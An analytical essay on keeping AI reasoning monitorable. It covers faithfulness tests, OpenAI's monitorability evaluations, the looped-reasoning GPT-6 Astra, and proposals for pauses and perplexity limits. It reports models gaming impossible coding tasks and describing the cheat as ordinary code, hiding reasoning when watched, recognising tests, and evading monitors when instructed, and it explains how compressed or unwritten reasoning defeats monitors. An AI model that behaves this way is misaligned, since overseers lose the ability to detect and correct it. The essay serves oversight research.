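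*Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even at the higher figure, one in four influenced answers doesn't mention the hint. But scores can nearly double between two versions of a test, so they are a poor guide to whether models are becoming more faithful unless researchers repeat exactly the same test. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did.

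Hint tests may also exaggerate the problem. A model can take a professor's advice without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. It would have a much greater need to write out its reasoning during a long, complicated break-in. The position paper criticised existing tests for failing to separate what a model tends to write from what it must write to succeed.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes a broader set of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some resemble the hint tests. In others, a model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, and a second AI system, the monitor, has to identify which one it used. A third group includes coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so the monitor has to detect that a model cheated if its program passes the tests.

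*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 1% of tasks, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, but it scores zero on this measure.

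Hints need a further adjustment, because a model may pick the hinted answer even without the hint. In an example from the paper, a model picks it 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the hinted answers, so a monitor gets full credit for flagging that share. This threshold is lenient because the model in the example actually follows the hint in 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could get full credit while missing about a quarter of the cases where the model followed the hint.

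OpenAI found most frontier models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. One clear exception was a test of whether a model was flattering its user, where scores were very low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models compared, but the monitors were all OpenAI models and may have been better at reading the style of other OpenAI models.

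The effect of RL was also mildly reassuring. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable fall midway through one of them. Two runs are a small sample, and Guan and colleagues warned that larger ones might reduce monitorability more. OpenAI has since published datasets and code from this work so other developers can report results from the same tests.

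### Reasoning in numbers

The largest potential drawback is that developers would have to give up designs that do more of the reasoning before any text appears. An ordinary model passes each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, passes it through some of the layers several times without writing anything between passes. Researchers sometimes call the numbers the model passes between loops "neuralese".

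Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* that looped models have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a developer that refused the technique would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. The saving might be much smaller in a frontier model, but even a modest one would be tempting because many business customers already complain about their AI bills.

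OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the alarm by saying that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Suppose GPT-4 could perform 100 steps in sequence before each token and Astra can perform 200. If Astra writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform 200,000 steps, but never more than 200 without writing a token. It would still depend heavily on its written reasoning to solve a hard problem.

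Developers can therefore limit the number of loops and take on only part of this burden. Critics worry mainly that OpenAI or a rival will keep raising the limit. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, adds that groups of agents might start communicating in neuralese because it is more efficient, and that switching back to natural language would then be hugely expensive. If so, a developer that waits to see whether neuralese is dangerous may find it much harder to give up.

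### Shorter reasoning

Each token of reasoning takes computing power to generate and makes the customer wait longer. A developer that trained a model to solve the same tasks with half as much reasoning would roughly halve the cost of generating that reasoning. The obvious way to do this is to reward shorter chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

A model rewarded for brevity may drift towards a private shorthand, because ordinary language is not the most compact way to record a calculation. It may also leave out a step that a monitor needs, though cutting repetition does no harm and might even help a human reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats both illegible reasoning and reasoning that is never written down as main ways for monitoring to fail. A developer that doesn't reward brevity avoids some of this risk, but pays for the extra tokens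 every time anyone uses the model.

Some models' reasoning has already drifted from ordinary English. A sample of GPT-5.5's reasoning in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins, "We need answer multiple choice." The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's style was more compressed than GPT-5.5's. Its testers could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but they found more phrases unclear and had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks. Overseers can still use reasoning like this, but they will miss more of it if they lack the context of the task.

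### Reasoning that looks good

Developers also give up an easy way to improve their products. During reinforcement learning, they could have an automated grader read the chain of thought and penalize careless logic, rude remarks or plans to cheat. The model would soon produce reasoning that a company would be comfortable showing its customers. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a small amount of this training can make a model both more capable and better behaved.

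Penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI's researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and give up the immediate gains it would bring.

OpenAI says it has tried to follow that advice since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes a rule against supervising the reasoning process. In practice, this means automated graders don't see the chain of thought when they score a model's work during RL. The company also hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users. If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would face pressure to train it to be polite and accurate.

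The rule against training on chains of thought is hard to keep. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning that leads to them. A developer can even break such a rule by accident, as Anthropic did when it trained on chains of thought.

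OpenAI's policy of hiding the reasoning from customers may keep that reasoning honest, but it also means fewer people can check it. Outsiders who want to monitor a model have to rely on summaries, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on some long simulated hacking tasks.

### A smaller model that thinks longer

A large model can do more computation before each token, so it may need to write out less of its reasoning. To measure how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range. It trained each one with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, let each reason for different lengths of time, and compared the monitorability of models with similar scores on standard tests.

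A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". In a hypothetical example, a large model uses five units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 5,000 units. A small model uses one unit per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 8,000 units. The developer uses 60% more computation for the same result, and the monitor gets eight times as much text.

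OpenAI also uses the term in a second sense. The developer in this example could spend the 8,000 units on letting the large model think for 1,600 tokens instead of switching to the small model. The large model would probably do slightly better, and the tax is then the capability the developer gives up by choosing the small one. In the March paper, the term had a third meaning, the gains a developer forgoes by not training the chain of thought directly. Anyone who claims that the monitorability tax is low therefore needs to specify which tax they mean.

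OpenAI called the loss of capability "small" but gave no single figure for it. It trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models fell well off the trend, so chance may have affected the results. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be higher on less familiar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time. If the small model in the example writes three times as fast as the large one, the customer still waits nearly three times as long. That delay would matter for a voice assistant, though perhaps not for an overnight research job.

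Monitoring itself also adds to the cost, by about 20% at OpenAI. Developers can limit the total by asking a model follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious. In preliminary tests, follow-up questions helped monitors most when the model's original reasoning was short. The useful information came mainly from the model's new chain of thought, and much less from its answers.

### Copying by rivals

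Readable reasoning is also valuable to competitors. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the weaker model can learn from a full chain of thought how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Kahn reports that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling frontier models, including by copying their reasoning steps.

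The disadvantage of readable reasoning comes mostly from *showing* it to customers. A developer can keep the text readable for its own monitors and give customers only a summary, as Google does with Gemini and Anthropic with newer Claude models. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning partly to prevent distillation, although Pachocki says keeping the reasoning monitorable was the bigger priority.

Secrecy has made independent measurement harder. Guan and colleagues had to leave recent Gemini and Claude models out of their comparison because they did not have access to those models' full reasoning. An embedded evaluator could read this reasoning on the developer's own computers, without the developer releasing it to every customer. That would cost the developer much less than publication and give outsiders more information than a summary does.

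### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors given everything the model produced did worse overall. Monitors given only its actions and answers did better, but OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

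Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought. Astra often left out the evidence that a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote little or no reasoning. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, so letting the model think for longer should recover some of the loss, though it would use more compute. However, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was longer in two tests, one of destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion could influence a diagnosis. In the medical test, the opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to explain them independently of that opinion.

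On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not think Astra's description was necessarily deliberate concealment, but a monitor that accepts it will miss the cheating either way.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make monitoring less reliable in future. One is controlling the chain of thought, which they tested by telling the model to follow rules about how it wrote its reasoning. The other is solving problems without any written reasoning.

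| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows a rule about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Maths problems it can solve half the time without written reasoning, by time required | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last result may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. The Institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade monitors. When OpenAI told Astra to evade them, it sometimes succeeded, but monitors that could also see its actions were much better at catching sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

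These results overturned a reassurance from March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this weakness as useful for safety. GPT-5.5 controlled its reasoning in only 1.7% of cases in the length range above, but most of that weakness disappeared within two model releases.

The cause of the decline affects how much it would cost to reverse. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, attributes it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this. It says general progress should have raised the time for maths without written reasoning to between five and nine minutes, not 30.9, and suggests that recurrent depth or some accidental training pressure contributed more than OpenAI believes.

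The critic's estimate is extrapolated from a few earlier models, and contamination could explain part of the gap. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in its architecture and has not published the evidence needed to settle the question. The best test would be to train two models that are identical except that one has loops, and compare them. If the loops cause the gap, OpenAI could remove them and pay more for computing. If the cause is intelligence itself, as OpenAI believes, keeping reasoning readable will mean giving up more capability with each generation, because a developer may have to use a weaker model.

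### The predicted race to the bottom

A comment posted online in 2025 was apparently written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. The commenter expected researchers to discover within a few years that much more reinforcement learning turns chains of thought into an alien but efficient language, and that models perform better if they can think in neuralese. Executives would then have to abandon readable reasoning or fall behind, unless the companies and the government agreed on a standard. The commenter expected most or all of them to abandon it.

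The second discovery came early, at least in a mild form. Less than two years after the comment, a leading developer was selling a model that did slightly more of its reasoning in numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had placed the shift to neuralese in March 2027. The project's Thomas Larsen at first took Astra as a sign that events were moving faster than in the scenario, but called it "great news" when Pachocki explained how limited the change was.

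The first discovery has not clearly happened. OpenAI's two large RL runs did little lasting damage to monitorability, and Astra's reasoning, though compressed, is still in English. But Korbak found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during RL, which had not happened with earlier models, so the 2025 results may no longer be a good guide.

The forecast also presented the choice as all or nothing, but OpenAI chose a middle option. It gained some of the benefit of recurrent depth and says it limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. That is better than the commenter expected, but OpenAI may not be able to maintain that limit if a rival goes further and gains a large advantage. The experts Kahn interviewed in September feared that other companies would copy and extend the method, but did not point to one that had.

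Developers have some reason of their own not to race. A company that cannot tell what its agents are doing will struggle to trust them with valuable work, and Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. This incentive is weaker if a less readable model appears to work well, because its lower price is an immediate advantage and an accident may never happen.

Coordination, the commenter's third option, has so far produced more support than concrete results. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications, and Korbak wants frontier companies to commit never to train a fully recurrent model. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit. A limit on depth would be a specific number, which evaluators could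 check if they could see the model's architecture. METR's access at Anthropic, the broadest that any developer has announced, does not include the architecture.

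## Whether demands for pauses and for readable reasoning compete

A developer that limits recurrent depth to keep its model's reasoning readable may need more computing power than a rival that doesn't, and so reach each new capability later. A pause also causes delay. A developer with a three-month lead may be able to do either without losing its lead, but not both, so anyone who asks for both needs to know roughly how much each would delay a developer.

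### How many months readable reasoning costs

Let *m* be the factor by which readable reasoning multiplies the computing power needed for a given capability. Let *g* be the factor by which a developer's effective computing power grows each year, counting both extra chips and better methods. The developer makes up for the tax after *t* years, when *g* to the power *t* equals *m*. Its lag in years is therefore:

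*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

If computing power grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit three times as productive over the same year, effective computing power grows by a factor *g* of 15. A requirement for readable reasoning that doubles the computing power needed would then delay a developer by ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.693 / 2.708 = 0.256 years, or about 3.1 months. If *g* is 30, the delay is about 2.4 months.

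| Computing needed, compared with unreadable reasoning | Example | Lag if *g* = 15 | Lag if *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Monitoring that adds 20% | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.6 times | The small model that thinks for longer | 2.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | Refusing loops that save 50% | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | Refusing loops that save 90% | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

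These growth rates are assumptions, and with slower growth the same tax causes a longer lag. If effective computing power only quadruples each year, a doubling takes six months. The lag rises slowly with the size of the tax because each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, so a 3.1-month lag would use up about half of that lead, and all of a three-month lead over an American rival.

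The formula can also convert a pause into an equivalent tax. At *g* = 15, a pause that delays everything by six weeks sets a developer back as much as a permanent 37% increase in the computing it needs. After that pause, a developer that began with a three-month lead could accept a readability tax of a little over 40% before its rival caught up. But if Lifland is right that Anthropic's hold on pretraining causes only two to three days of effective delay, the hold is equivalent to a tax of about 2%, and a pause this narrow hardly competes with readable reasoning.

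A constant tax causes a fixed lag. If *m* stays at 2, the developer remains 3.1 months behind where it would otherwise be, however long it keeps the reasoning readable, because its effective computing power still grows fifteenfold a year. If the tax doubles every year, the lag rises from 3.1 months to 6.1 after one year and 9.2 after two. The developer's effective computing power then grows only 7.5-fold a year, so it progresses at about three-quarters of its rival's speed, as if it paused for three months every year.

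The dispute over Astra therefore matters greatly for the long-term cost. If greater intelligence makes models harder to monitor, as OpenAI believes, the cost will probably grow with each generation. If loops are mainly responsible, the cost of avoiding them may stay roughly constant, unless developers find ways to save more by adding more loops.

The formula may overstate the lag because it applies the tax to all of a developer's computing, while readable reasoning may affect only part of it. If half the computing is used to generate reasoning and only that half doubles, total needs rise by 50% and the lag is 1.8 months. The developer might also avoid falling behind by accepting lower profits and buying more chips. However, the formula leaves out the wait for a long answer, which more chips can't always shorten.

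A developer can't get back time lost to a pause, but it could regain most of the 3.1 months lost to keeping reasoning readable if it switched to unreadable reasoning and retrained its models. This option is useful if a rival turns out to be closer than expected, but it is also a constant temptation, strongest in a close race.

If AI begins to speed up research, pauses set developers back more relative to requirements for readable reasoning. At *g* = 30, a full six-week delay is equivalent to a 48% tax instead of 37%. Supporters of a pause may accept this, because extra weeks are also more valuable when capabilities are rising quickly.

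### When bad findings trigger a pause

A rule that bad test results trigger a pause gives developers a reason not to look for them. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a six-week pause costs a developer $0.5bn if its rival continues, while society gains $100bn. If the developer thinks a test has a 30% chance of triggering that pause, running the test costs the developer $0.15bn on average, while skipping it costs society $30bn on average. With a four-month pause, the developer's average cost rises to $6.6bn, so requiring a longer pause can make it more reluctant to test.

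A developer can avoid a bad result without cancelling the test, by choosing easier tasks, setting its monitors to raise fewer alarms, or keeping the result private. Westover warns that tying the pace of development to safety arguments would discourage companies from releasing models externally or running cyber evaluations in which the models might misbehave. People outside the companies would then know less about frontier capabilities and might feel safer than they should.

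In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into outside systems during tests. A company that had run fewer tests would have had fewer incidents to report and faced less pressure to pause. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of how competitive pressure can discourage disclosure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

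Readable reasoning makes this incentive worse, because it helps a developer find its own model's misconduct. Suppose two developers' models try to cheat equally often, and monitors catch 80% of the attempts by the model with readable reasoning but only 40% of those by the other. The first developer records twice as many incidents, so a simple rule based on incident counts could make it pause twice as often.

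A pause may in turn give the developer a reason to abandon readable reasoning. At *g* = 15, a developer that has lost six weeks can make up the time with any technique that cuts its computing needs by about 27%. Loops would be more than enough if they saved as much in frontier models as they have in studies. No developer is known to have adopted unreadable reasoning to catch up after a pause. Astra came out soon after OpenAI's summer pauses, but OpenAI must have chosen its architecture before pretraining began.

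Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. A developer that has just paused is more likely to face such a rival.

### Making disclosure worthwhile

One remedy is to let outsiders decide which tests a developer must run and when. If skipping a required test has the same consequence as failing it, the developer gains nothing by avoiding the test. The outsiders would also need to choose some of the test tasks, or the developer could meet the schedule with easy ones.

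The rule should also treat inconclusive evidence as a reason to stop. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote much less in its chain of thought when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A developer benefits from such uncertainty if it must pause only after finding clear misconduct. Requiring evidence that monitors work before the developer can proceed would make unreadable reasoning a commercial disadvantage. This stricter rule would sometimes hold back a safe model, which has to be weighed against the incentive to keep reasoning readable.

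A developer should also face a shorter pause for a problem it reports than for one it hides. Suppose a reported problem leads to a two-week pause, and a hidden one to a twelve-week pause if someone discovers it. Reporting then means a shorter pause on average whenever the chance of discovery is above one in six. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers raise that chance, so they can change a company's behaviour even when they find nothing.

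Evaluators need to be able to publish what they find. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo Research may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm information from employees. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Publishing that assessment would make it harder for OpenAI to let the readability of reasoning decline unnoticed.

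Congress could require some of this disclosure. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff and mandatory incident reports to Congress might win veto-proof majorities. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so many Republicans would have to agree.

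Another option is to slow development regardless of test results, through a waiting period or Larsen and Dean's audited cap on computing power. Under either rule, a developer can report a dangerous model without prolonging its own slowdown, though bad publicity might still deter it from reporting.

### A limit that lifts when monitoring improves

The two demands can also complement each other. Readable reasoning makes a pause more productive, because investigators can see what a model was trying to do and check whether a repair changed it. A pause can give researchers time to find cheaper ways of keeping reasoning readable, or to test whether loops caused Astra's decline.

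On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to connect demands for pauses and for readable reasoning in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Frontier developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, "such as the development of a successor to CoT [chain-of-thought] monitors" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*).

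Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* explains that a model has a perplexity of 10 if it narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is about 0.92, close to GPT-4's score on OpenAI's test data.

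| Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet identify |

The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. The differences look small, but each is an average over many tokens, and Pachocki believes that progress on this kind of prediction is the main source of new capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

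Pachocki expects something similar to happen in AI research, perhaps with a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested or trained. AI will help with monitoring research too, but he doubts it will help enough to keep up.

Altman and Brockman supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit, they think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Altman added that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the near term.

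A limit of this kind could reward a developer for readable reasoning. For example, a developer with an unreadable model might reach the limit 3.1 months before a rival with a readable one. Suppose the first developer needs eight months to show that it can monitor its model, and the rival needs two. The rival then passes the limit 5.1 months after the first developer reached it, and nearly three months before the first developer can pass it. Readable reasoning would save the rival more time than it added, as long as the first developer really did stop at the limit.

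A perplexity limit might also encourage designs that are easier to monitor. Written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its measured perplexity, so developers at the limit could still improve their models by letting them reason for longer, which generally makes them easier to monitor. Loops should lower perplexity if they help a model predict the next token, so they could help a developer reach the limit more cheaply but would help less after that.

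However, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Once developers had one, they might abandon readable text. That would be reasonable if the new method worked at least as well, but a method based on a model's internal activity might catch known kinds of misconduct and miss new ones. Keeping both would be safer until researchers had used the new method on several generations of models.

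### Whether perplexity is a good measure

Critics first object that scores from different companies aren't comparable. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that scores depend on the test data and on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. For example, two models may predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokeniser divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the models score 0.8 and 1.0 per token. Evaluators can correct for the difference in tokenisers by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives both models 0.2.

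Differences in data are harder to correct. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code that it kept out of training, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). An equally capable rival model may score worse on this sample because it was trained on less code in OpenAI's style. The limit would then allow the rival to build a stronger model than OpenAI could.

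Companies can at least test their models on the same data. HeadTopics reports that Microsoft AI's base model, MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, also welcomed OpenAI's initiative, though that falls short of agreeing to a limit. A shared test should include many kinds of text and code, and evaluators should keep it secret. A developer near the limit would want a bad score, and might get one by removing material similar to the test data from pretraining and training on it later.

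A more serious objection is that perplexity does not measure capability gained after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have barely restrained the reasoning models OpenAI built in those years. Pachocki himself acknowledges this weakness, according to Mint's *Explained*.

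Philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes the same shift from pretraining to RL. Ord calculates that a model can learn only a thousandth to a millionth as much information per hour of training from RL as from pretraining. If so, RL may be an expensive way around a limit on pretraining, but developers showed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that they are willing to pay for it.

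The objection is weaker now than it would have been in 2024, because pretraining has begun to improve again. Mowshowitz sees a huge gap between the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Ord worries that measurement error may partly explain the shape of OpenAI's graph, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an error explains the pattern.

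A perplexity limit also covers gains from better methods, which a limit on training compute can miss. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before it has a finished model that could misuse tools or recognise an alignment test. O'Shei would prefer tests of what an agent does in an isolated environment, including whether it stays within its permissions. Those tests measure the danger more directly, but they come later, and a model may behave differently when it recognises them. Pachocki wants other measurements as well as perplexity, so developers could use both.

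Nobody knows which score would be dangerous. Pachocki says the capabilities at 0.91 and 0.76 weren't obvious in advance, and that OpenAI may not even be testing for those that will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. That range is an extrapolation, and he hasn't proposed it as the limit. Equal drops in the score also won't bring equal gains in capability. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, so the score has a minimum, which is unknown, and small improvements near it may matter more. These uncertainties are a reason to set the first limit early.

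### The milestone and the missing enforcer

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. The milestone for passing it is equally vague, since "a successor to CoT monitors" could mean a method that reliably detects hidden plans or a new product that does somewhat better than a monitor reading Astra's shortened reasoning.

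A usable milestone would specify a result. For example, developers might have to catch 95% of sabotage attempts and clear 95% of honest work, including when the model had information about the monitor and tried to evade it. Evaluators would repeat the test with tasks the developer hadn't seen. Even then, models taught to attempt sabotage for the test might hide it less well than a model that attempted sabotage without being taught to.

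The proposal also has no one to enforce it. Altman linked it to the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to develop safety standards, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and not legally enforceable. A private agreement to stop at the same score could break competition law. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and developers of freely downloadable models would accept a shared limit.

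OpenAI has at least made a start by publishing its own scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric for pacing and hoped other companies would publish theirs. But publishing scores without an agreement on limits is risky. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities, and these scores could show rivals how close the race is. If OpenAI had to stop at a published score while its rivals continued, the rivals would know how far they had to go to catch up.

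Westover objects more broadly to any plan that lets companies continue until someone judges the next step too dangerous. He compares such plans to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a perfect test of whether releasing a model would cause harm would miss the risk that someone might steal the methods used to build it. Rivals and foreign governments also have little reason to believe a company that only promises to stop later, whereas an immediate slowdown would show that it was serious.

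Pachocki's proposal avoids some of these problems. A perplexity limit would apply to training and could take effect well before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous. Developers would know in advance where they had to stop. But they would still need to make a safety case before continuing, and Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If the pressure to resume were strong, reviewers might accept a weak safety case and let a dangerous project continue.

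Westover also worries that a demand for proof could stop development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary build it first. Development could stop for that long under Pachocki's plan if no successor to chain-of-thought monitoring proved workable. Developers would then have to choose between an indefinite pause and a lower standard, so they should agree beforehand who could change the milestone and on what evidence.

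### Which demand to make

Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to endorse but hard to defend. A request for a pause is easier to understand. A pause suits a developer that has particular flaws to fix, and a developer with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. But once the pause ends, the developer is free to make its next model's reasoning less readable.

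Asking developers to keep their models' reasoning readable can protect every later model, and it gives evaluators evidence about when a pause is necessary. The effect on a developer's lead over competitors is less certain. A small, constant disadvantage from readable reasoning may reduce that lead less than a broad pause would, but a disadvantage that keeps growing could reduce it far more. If a developer will accept only one of the two requests, readability is probably the better one, because the developer can still pause later but may find it very difficult to return to readable text once its agents depend on neuralese (reasoning in internal vectors instead of words).

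Making a pause conditional on readable reasoning is better still if readability can be measured well enough. A developer then has to pause only if its model fails the test. If the chance of failure is 25% and the pause lasts three months, the expected delay is about three weeks. The developer can reduce that chance by investing in monitoring, which gives it a reason to do the safety work before anyone forces it to stop.

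To deter a developer from using unreadable reasoning, the threatened pause must be long enough to cancel the lead it would gain. If loops save half the computing power, they put a developer 3.1 months ahead at *g* = 15, so threatening a six-week pause won't deter it. If they save 90%, the pause would have to last more than ten months. A pause that lasts until monitoring meets the standard again is therefore better, because a developer can't wait it out and keep the advantage.

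A developer could promise on its own to stop a training run if monitorability fell below a stated score, but it would risk losing its lead to a rival with a less readable model. A law that applied the same condition to all American companies could remove much of that risk among them. Legislators would first need a shared monitorability test, and OpenAI's published datasets are a starting point for building one.
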